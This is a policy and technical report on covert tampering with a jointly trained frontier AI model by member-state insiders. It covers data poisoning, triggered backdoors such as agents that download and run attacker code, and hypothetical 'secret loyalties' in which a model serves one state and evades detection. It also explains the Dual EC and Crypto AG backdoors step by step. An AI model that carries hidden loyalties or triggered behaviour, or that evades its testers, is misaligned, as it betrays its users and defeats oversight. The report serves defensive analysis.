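# Covert Tampering with a Jointly Trained AI Model by Member-State Insiders

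## A model built by several states and the staff who could tamper with it

A joint model is a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) that several states train together, through a project they all fund, staff and oversee. Its staff would come from the member states, and some might be member-state insiders, people who have legitimate access to the project but secretly act for one member state. An insider could secretly add material to the training data, or interfere with the later stages that shape the model's behaviour, so that the finished model favours one state or misbehaves when that state gives a signal.

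Reviewers can read the source code of ordinary software. A trained model is mostly a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the model will do. The other members could therefore unknowingly rely on a model that serves one partner's interests, or wrongly believe that a partner had tampered with it.

### Intelsat for AGI

No joint model exists as of December 2026, but there are designs for one. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is unusually specific and comes with a draft treaty. Forethought uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI" because it borrows its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation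 that set up the first global satellite communications network.

It would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter because the world's chip supply depends on them. Voting power would depend on equity. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, an average of just under 2% each. Another 10% would be for countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and later joiners could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy equity, but would get no votes.

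Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US could carry them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), though the draft treaty mentions only the share of votes. These major decisions include the choice of company to build the model, the limits on what values it may have, and the dates of deployment and any release of the weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving the allies real influence over a few big questions and leaving the rest to the US makes the US more likely to agree and the project less likely to get bogged down in bureaucracy.

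The project would hire one or more companies to build the model; Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Half the computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries, with kill switches available to the leaders of every founding member. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights.

Most of these safeguards are against actions everyone would notice, such as the US seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Covert tampering gets much less attention. The draft treaty has members constrain the model's written principles so that it is not "loyal to any single country or any single person", but it describes no way to check whether a finished model complies. Forethought concedes that involving more actors could make information security harder. The author calls the note work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not plan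 to develop it further, so it is best read as a worked example of what a joint project might look like.

### How close anyone is to building one

The case for pooling resources grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable. It later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that the episode reminded allies how much their access depends on Washington, and that some now argue middle powers should build frontier models together. Building them alone looks like a poor alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually.

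The most relevant project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is a few days old. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, has initial funding of more than 1 billion euros and should open in the second quarter of 2027. If the growth in computing continues, Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade,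 which is very roughly a thousand times EFAI's initial funding.

In a second European effort, the European Commission picked the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source frontier model fluent in all 24 official EU languages, as Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reports. This is probably the closest current project to a multinational state-backed model. It still differs from a shared project in which several governments place their own people, because a company leads the consortium and the Commission sponsors it.

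Larger sums are going to projects that are further from a joint model. In September, 19 EU countries launched a programme of over ten billion euros for industrial AI. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes it as an attempt to build a European AI ecosystem. In July, the EU also opened a 30-billion-euro call for up to seven very large data centres. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about one billion euros of that was committed at the time, and that the chips were still going to be American.

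Other countries want to supervise frontier models together without building one. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. By October, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the number of countries at more than 30.

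No group of states is close to having a fully joint project. EFAI could become one if it trains a large model and its seven governments put staff inside it, but neither is certain.

### From raw text to a released model

Who could tamper with a joint model depends on who touches it, and that changes as the work goes on. The stages run roughly in this order:

1. Data collectors gather text, code and images from the public web and from private owners. In a joint project the member states would contribute as well, so staff at national archives, broadcasters or ministries might handle material long before it reaches the project.
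2. Data engineers write filters, which are programs that throw out duplicates, junk and anything that looks harmful or planted. Everyone who can read the filters knows what gets past them.
3. Pre-training engineers run the long first stage of learning, in which the model picks up language and knowledge from a huge body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. They save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Technicians at the data centres have their hands on the machines themselves.
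4. Post-training researchers turn the result into a usable assistant. They train it on example answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, so the people who write and rate answers, often outside contractors, have an influence here too.
5. Evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves, and report to the people who decide on its release.
6. The project's leadership approves the release, and operations staff copy the final weights to the machines that will serve users.

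*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat analysis aimed at US policymakers, treats the training data in stages 3 and 4 as the main way in. An insider could poison the data by adding material that teaches the model something its builders did not intend. The paper rates direct editing of the weights as a lesser concern, because crude edits leave marks, such as a mass of weights set to zero or a sudden jump in the model's error compared with earlier checkpoints. It does warn of a swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts its weights in place of the real ones.

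The technical staff best placed to notice tampering are often also best placed to do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a structure for a US-only government project in which the technical teams, who see trouble first, report it to an internal audit team, a separate risk-monitoring team and a board with binding authority. This is sensible for catching unexpected dangerous capabilities, because the engineers have no reason to hide them. But if one of the engineers is a member-state insider who is tampering with the model, the first report has to come from that insider or from a colleague who happens to notice.

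### What counts as tampering

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, which for an AI project are mainly the weights. Availability means keeping the system running. Integrity means keeping a model, its data and its equipment free from secret or unauthorised change. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention. Companies protect availability because they lose money when their service goes down, and the theft of weights has at least prompted some serious work on defences.

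A joint project makes protecting the model's integrity even more important relative to preventing theft. Members have less reason to steal a model that they partly own and can already use, but a secret change to it can give one member something the shared arrangement denies to everyone.

The change can either sabotage the model, for example by making it less intelligent or wasteful with computing power, or subvert it so that it serves someone's interests. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is fairly easy to catch because developers constantly measure performance. A member also has little reason to sabotage a model it is paying for, though it might if it were privately backing a rival model. Subversion is more tempting, and Banerjee and Aarne divide it into three grades.

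The mildest form of tampering is slant, a consistent tilt in the model's answers towards one political or ideological view. Because the tilt is constant, testers can look for it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. It is harder to agree on what an untilted answer would be, and a member accused of slant could reply that the model's answers are simply right. Banerjee and Aarne admit that neutrality is contested even inside one country, and a joint project would have to settle what counts as neutral between governments that may disagree about a border or a war.

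A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A coding model might leave subtle security holes in software it writes for one country's ministries but write sound software for everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage. Backdoors are harder to find than slant because a tester who never finds the trigger sees only normal behaviour. They are also feasible with today's techniques.

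The most serious form of tampering is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition deliberately trained into a model to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. In the sophisticated form that most worries Banerjee and Aarne, the model needs no trigger. It works for its principal across many situations, adapts to avoid detection and waits for good opportunities. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for this but might acquire them in the near future, so a project that would start training a year or more from now may face this risk. They add that the same poisoned data could give a weak model a crude bias and a much stronger one a loyalty that it pursues with some skill. If they are right, members cannot judge how serious the tampering is from the poisoned data alone, because its effect depends heavily on how capable the model turns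 out to be.

### Why an insider from a member state is different

An outside hacker who wants to poison a frontier model can plant text on public websites, but the text may never enter the training data, a filter may remove it, or it may have an unintended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". They open their report with an invented case in which Chinese intelligence avoids these problems by stealing engineers' credentials, entering the company's systems and learning how its filters work. A member-state insider could skip the theft and the break-in, because reading the filters may be part of the job. The insider may also have access to post-training data, most of which is private. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than they check text from the web.

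An insider's opportunities to tamper also depend on seniority. Junior engineers work directly with the data and the weights, while senior managers can override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. A government choosing staff to send to the project could try to place one of each.

A member government could also order the tampering itself. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and they note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. In a joint project, a government doesn't need to recruit anyone, because it can send people who are already loyal to it and give them technical help from home. Fear of prosecution deters ordinary insiders, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the state best placed to prosecute gave the order.

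Insiders also have more to lose than outside attackers. A member caught tampering could lose its partners, its investment and its access to the model, none of which an outside attacker has. An insider also works under a known name, on systems that may log every action. These risks deter tampering only if the other members have a fair chance of catching it and are willing to say so when they do.

The second condition is awkward in a joint project. A company can suspend an employee it distrusts on fairly weak evidence. Here, suspending someone comes close to accusing a partner government, and colleagues who have to keep working with that government's staff will want to be very sure first. The voting rules can make enforcement harder still. Under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes. If the insider worked for the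 US, the other members together would have at most 48%, and the draft has no rule that suspends an accused member's vote, so the US could block enforcement. A small founder could not do this alone, though its allies might still shield it.

### Five states, a fifth each

Suppose that, in a simpler project than Forethought's, five states, A to E, train a joint model and have one vote each. The project has 1,000 staff, 200 from each state, who work in mixed teams at every stage. Each state supplies 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

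At best, State A can vouch for its own fifth of the data and staff. It must either trust the other 8 trillion tokens and 800 people or find a way to check them, and each of the other four states is in the same position. An attacker needs far less than a fifth of the data, since a few hundred planted documents have been enough in experiments.

Now suppose State E has an obvious motive, perhaps a territorial dispute with State A, and some of its staff work on the filters and on post-training. E may have told a few of them to tamper with the model, or it may have done nothing. A, B, C and D don't know which. If E is innocent, it would like to prove it but has no obvious way to do so.

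## Earlier state backdoors in shared technology: Dual_EC_DRBG and Crypto AG

Governments have been in the position of A, B, C and D before, with encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects American communications, supplied an algorithm that became an international standard and probably contained a deliberate backdoor. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world.

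### What a random number generator does

Encryption depends on numbers that nobody can guess. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use random numbers to make the secret key that scrambles their messages. They also openly send some random numbers, called nonces, which only need to be different every time.

Computers can collect only a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events, so an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a hidden number, its state, and at each step computes an output and a new state from the old one. Each step is deterministic, so anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later outputs, including those that become secret keys. A safe generator must therefore make it infeasible to work back from an output to the state, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen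 explain in *Dual EC* (2015).

### The algorithm and its skeleton key

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC) does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. A fixed rule for adding two points gives a third point on the same curve. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding up s copies of P, which gives another point, sP. Computing sP from s and P is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP when the numbers are 256 bits long.

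The standard publishes the curve and two points on it, P and Q. The hidden state s is a 256-bit number. If x(...) means the first coordinate of a point, and the current state is s₁, one step of the generator looks like this:

- Output: r₁ = x(s₁Q), without its first 16 bits
- Next state: s₂ = x(s₁P)

An outsider who sees the output would have to solve the hard problem to find s₁. But P and Q lie on the same curve, and there is some number d for which P = dQ. If somebody picked the two points independently at random, nobody knows d, and finding it is the same hard problem again. If somebody picked d first and calculated one point from the other, that person has a skeleton key and can use it as follows:

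1. Take one output and try every value of the missing 16 bits. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and one of them gives the complete r₁.
2. Use the equation of the curve to turn r₁ back into the point R = s₁Q. The equation also allows R's mirror image, which works equally well.
3. Multiply by d. Since dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ), the result is s₁P.
4. Read off the first coordinate of s₁P, which is the next state, s₂.

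The attacker never needs s₁ itself. Wrong guesses in step 1 lead to wrong predictions, so the attacker can eliminate those guesses by comparing each prediction with what the victim sends next.

The attack also works on real software. A team including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen attacked several widely used implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. The real d isn't public, so the team replaced the standard's points with its own. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took about two seconds against one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and about an hour against another. The hardest Microsoft case took a little over three hours. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a thousand processors would finish most of the attacks within a minute. An attacker can also record traffic now and decrypt it years later.

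### How it became a standard

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published Dual EC without naming a designer. John Kelsey, who co-wrote the standard, confirmed years later that the algorithm came from the NSA. In an early draft, Kelsey had asked "one of the NSA guys" for help with a passage on generators of this kind, because it was at the limit of Kelsey's competence.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had meanwhile drafted its own standard without Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The US objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. Bernstein and colleagues call this a takeover of the ISO process. It may not have looked suspicious at the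 time, since a country that brings a long, finished text often gets its way. Still, one member replaced a draft that most of the others had already accepted.

Several people noticed the problem before the standards were final. In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker needs. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that the significance of the reply had not been clear at the time.

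Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the backdoor by January 2005, and the company applied to patent both using it and avoiding it. The application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until 2013. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack to the American standards committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but the same document advised against doing so, and products that used user-generated points could not get certified.

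Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, made the attack public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said only that a backdoor was possible, because they couldn't know whether anyone held d. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Other researchers had already shown that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and academic cryptographers assumed nobody would use it.

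In September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and its standards. NIST's records at the time listed Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security 10 million dollars to make it the default.

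NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm, and removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and did not say that the NSA had planted a backdoor. In July, an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), found procedural weaknesses and recommended hiring more cryptographers. It said that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* attributed the failure to too little expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA.

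The review covered NIST's procedures but not the NSA's, so it could explain how NIST approved a bad algorithm and still not address whether someone had made it bad on purpose.

### What is proved about intent

It is mathematically proven that whoever generated P and Q could have kept a skeleton key, d. The documents and Kelsey's statements show that the NSA generated them, knew of the weakness before the standard came out, and discouraged a safer way of choosing Q. It is an inference that the NSA kept or used d. On their website, Project Bullrun, Bernstein and colleagues do not try to settle whether the NSA created Dual EC with a backdoor.

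The inference is still strong. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Other details also support it. The 2006 version let software mix in extra input as it ran, which often stopped the attack, and a revision in March 2007 removed this obstacle. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have done this better. In 2008, an NSA employee also co-wrote a proposal for TLS connections to reveal more random data. The stated justification made little sense to cryptographers, and the change would have reduced the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 65,000.

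Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to pick their own points. He challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life, and researchers have since shown that it does, using points they generated themselves. George's account doesn't explain the payment to RSA Security or the instruction to Johnson.

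The NSA could have avoided the dispute by deriving Q from a hash of a public text. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can steer it towards a chosen result, so anyone could have checked that the designers had no way of knowing d. NIST could have recommended a Q made this way and still certified the NSA's older devices, which is why the veto Johnson described looks so bad.

### Someone else takes over the backdoor

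In 2008, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, the American company Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies, including parts of the US government, used these devices to encrypt traffic between their networks. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues examined the software in 2016 in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. A later version of the paper, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructs the software's history from dozens of releases.

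Juniper used its own Q in place of the NSA's and fed Dual EC's output into a second generator so that outsiders would not see the raw output. But the second generator never ran, because two parts of the program shared a counter that had already reached its final value by the time the generator was due to start. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The attack needs nonces of at least 26 bytes, and the same release lengthened them from 20 bytes to 32. As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so it isn't clear whether the changes were accidental or whether somebody held the matching d from the start.

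In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The only other change the generator needed was to the expected answer of a built-in self-test. From then until December 2015, Juniper shipped devices whose traffic the intruder could presumably read, and anyone who had held the old key was locked out. Customers couldn't have detected the change by testing, because without d they couldn't distinguish the new output from the old. A certification laboratory had also missed the broken second generator. In 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that it used its own Q and that the second generator protected them, but both statements were false by then.

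Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review. It first fixed the problem by restoring the old Q, and promised to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings. The researchers confirmed that the attack was practical by buying a NetScreen device, installing their own Q and decrypting individual connections from the recorded traffic alone. They could tell from the software what had changed and roughly when, but not who had changed it.

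### Crypto AG

The intent behind Crypto AG is much better documented. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had been cooperating with American intelligence for years when the CIA and the BND bought the company together in 1970. The National Security Archive (2020) traces this cooperation to a 1951 meeting in Washington between Hagelin and the American codebreaker William Friedman. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that the two agencies signed the secret purchase agreement in Munich, and that the CIA called the operation Minerva and the BND Rubicon.

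Crypto AG sold two grades of machine. Both scrambled messages and would have looked normal to a customer, but intelligence services that knew the design of the "weak" grade could break its encryption with a realistic amount of effort. The grade depended on the customer. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, accepts that Switzerland only ever received strong machines from the company. Foreign governments bought the weak ones. The buyers seem to have included one of Switzerland's neighbours, whose machine Swiss experts later examined. In 1988, Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to obtain the company's machines through middlemen.

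In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad and analysing it, which took until 1982. In 1983 the office concluded that it could neither prove the allegation nor rule it out. The machine's circuits didn't match the user manual, which was suspicious but not proof. The office then concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used and had no time left for the police's question.

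The case of Hans Bühler, a sales engineer for the company, revived the allegation. Iran arrested him in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He returned in January 1993 and lost his job that spring, and the press covered his story. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees and directors. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had just heard rumours. The search for the company's owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation that held West German money, and in May 1995 the police reported that they had not been able to identify the real owners.

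The Swiss foreign intelligence service had had reliable information since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG, and it was collecting technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself. When the police were investigating, the service told them that it had no indication of foreign intelligence behind the company. GPDel found that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans above the criminal inquiry, which it had no authority to do. Only the head of the service and one or two others knew at any time, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019.

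The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, and the Americans continued the operation. It became public in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television published findings from an internal CIA history of it. GPDel obtained a copy and had no doubt that it was authentic, though it contained some mistakes about Switzerland. Many specialists were unsurprised. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) said the story was not new.

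### What the two cases suggest for a joint project

The party that supplies a design has a large advantage over those who review it. Unlike the NSA, NIST did not know where Q came from, and it relied on the NSA for the expertise it would have needed to object. In a joint project, the member with the strongest engineers will probably write the filters and the training code, and the others may end up asking that member whether its work is safe.

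Switzerland did better as a buyer because it had experts who could inspect the machines and influence their design. GPDel thinks this is possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture domestically. But even domestic suppliers were not always safe. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that a second Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and that the government only found out between 2002 and 2008.

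Technical review was better at finding weaknesses than at identifying who was responsible. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to show that a backdoor was possible. Public evidence of intent came from Snowden's leak for Dual EC, six years after the 2007 warning, and from the CIA's own history for Crypto AG, 43 years after the 1977 warning. If a joint project waits for proof of intent before acting, the model could be out of use before the proof arrives.

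Warnings did little to deter customers. Juniper adopted Dual EC after the attack on it was public, and Crypto AG stayed in business until 2018, more than two decades after the Bühler affair. Some customers may never have heard the warnings. Others may have had no better supplier, or may have been satisfied by a certificate. Members of a joint project would find it even harder to abandon the model, because they would have paid for it and might have nothing comparable of their own.

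Finally, a backdoor doesn't necessarily stay with the state that planted it. At Juniper, an intruder took over the mechanism by replacing a single point. In the Crypto AG case, the signals intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened algorithms through an alliance called Maximator, and Switzerland exploited the same weakness separately. None of them warned the customers. In the five-state project, if State B discovered State E's backdoor in the joint model, it might likewise prefer to use it quietly. The lack of an alarm from any member would then be only weak evidence that the model is clean.

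### Where a trained model differs from a cipher

Dual EC consists of two short formulas and two published points. A cryptographer can read them, ask where the points came from and prove that a secret number exists that would let its holder predict the generator's output. A trained model has no such specification, and no single weight corresponds to Q. The NSA could easily have avoided this problem in Dual EC by deriving Q from a hash of public text, but nobody can derive a model's weights that way.

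In some respects, the attacker has a harder task with a model than with Dual EC. The key d works exactly and every time, because the mathematics guarantees it. A model has to learn planted behaviour, and may learn it badly or lose it in later training. A slant also shows in the model's ordinary answers, whereas a tester without d can't detect the backdoor from Dual EC's output.

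## Planting a backdoor through training data

Several research groups have measured how many planted examples are needed to train a backdoor into a model, and how much of its effect remains after the rest of training. Most of their results are bad news for a joint project, although the best-known one concerns a backdoor that few attackers would want.

### How a model learns a trigger

During pre-training, the model goes through a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss at that point is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss.

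If a few hundred training documents contain a strange string of characters that is always followed by the same kind of text, the training program can reduce the loss on those passages only by making that kind of text more probable after the string. Because the string occurs nowhere else, no other documents pull the weights back towards normal continuations, as millions would if it were a common word. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the result a learned conditional instruction. It works much like an "if" statement in a program, but there is no line of code where someone could find it.

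Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write down what the attacker is after. Let f₀ be the clean model, f the poisoned one, x an ordinary input and τ(x) the same input with the trigger added. The attacker wants two things:

- f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so that the model behaves normally without the trigger
- f(τ(x)) = the output the attacker has chosen

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. The false-trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it, and a careful attacker keeps this rate near zero.

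Ordinary tests only check how the model behaves without the trigger, so a poisoned model passes them. Guessing triggers doesn't help much, because there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters alone, and a trigger can also be a phrase, a date or a file name. A drop in general quality is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that performance on clean text gets worse as the poisoned share of the data grows, but they needed larger shares than backdoor researchers use, and they did not test backdoors.

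### 250 documents are enough for gibberish

In the largest experiment of its kind at the time, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a simple backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data. That assumption was fairly reassuring, since even 0.1% of a frontier model's data is an enormous amount of text.

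The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). It trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

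Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that the team chose this behaviour because it shows up in a model straight after pre-training. Researchers can reliably measure many worse behaviours, such as writing insecure code, only after further training for the task.

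The team measured gibberish using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 20 equally likely ones. The team had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

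The 13-billion-parameter model needed about as many poisoned documents as the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

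They also tested whether the result was specific to gibberish. Starting from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. They guess that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn to associate the trigger with the switch.

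### What 250 documents come to in the five-state project

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. In the five-state project, State E supplies 2 trillion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000,000 = 0.000021%

That is about one token in 4.8 million. If all of E's documents were as long as the poisoned ones, E would hand over about 1.2 billion documents, and someone reading them at random would have to read about 3.3 million for a 50% chance of coming across a poisoned one.

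This calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a much bigger model. The project's 10 trillion tokens are about 38 times the largest training set in the experiment, and nobody has published a test at that scale. If the number of documents needed grew in proportion to the training data, E would need about 9,600 documents, or 16 million tokens, which is still only 0.0008% of its contribution.

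The near-constant number of documents therefore matters more for outsiders than for member states. An outsider may struggle to get even a few thousand documents into the data, while a state that supplies a fifth of it could easily add either number. Anthropic makes the related point that attackers were already limited mainly by their access to the data, and much less by how many examples they could add once they had it.

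### Harder behaviours need more poison

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish does little harm, and a member state would usually rather have the model leak something or write bad code for a rival. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that no one has shown that 250 documents can teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

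A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pre-training data and kept the post-training data clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it, which would give the attacker almost full control of the user's machine.

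The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some demonstrated the behaviour in invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Others stated the rule as fact in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. The plain statements worked much better, probably because the model learned them as facts it could apply in new settings, while later training on clean conversations easily overwrote a pattern it had only imitated.

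They also compared two triggers. One was a run of rare punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table gives the results for the plain statements after all post-training. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

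| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger also worked on paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned documents. For a joint model, the equivalent trigger might be a folder named after another member's defence ministry. State E would not have to do anything after the release, because the ministry's staff would supply the trigger every day.

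Normal tests did not reveal the backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without a trigger, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command.

But these results required far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. When they cut this to 2,500 documents, the success rate of the rare-punctuation trigger fell to 1.4% in a single training run. They did not test the stronger file-path trigger at such low rates. So a few hundred documents can train a model to produce gibberish, but there is little evidence that so few can plant a useful and durable backdoor.

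Success rose steeply with model size, and if that continues, a frontier model might need much less poison than a small one. A member state could supply even 0.1% of the training data. In the five-state project, that would be 10 billion tokens, or half a percent of what E contributes. But E would then be putting the same false rule into millions of documents, and the other members would have a much better chance of noticing.

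### Outsiders reach the web, insiders reach the rest

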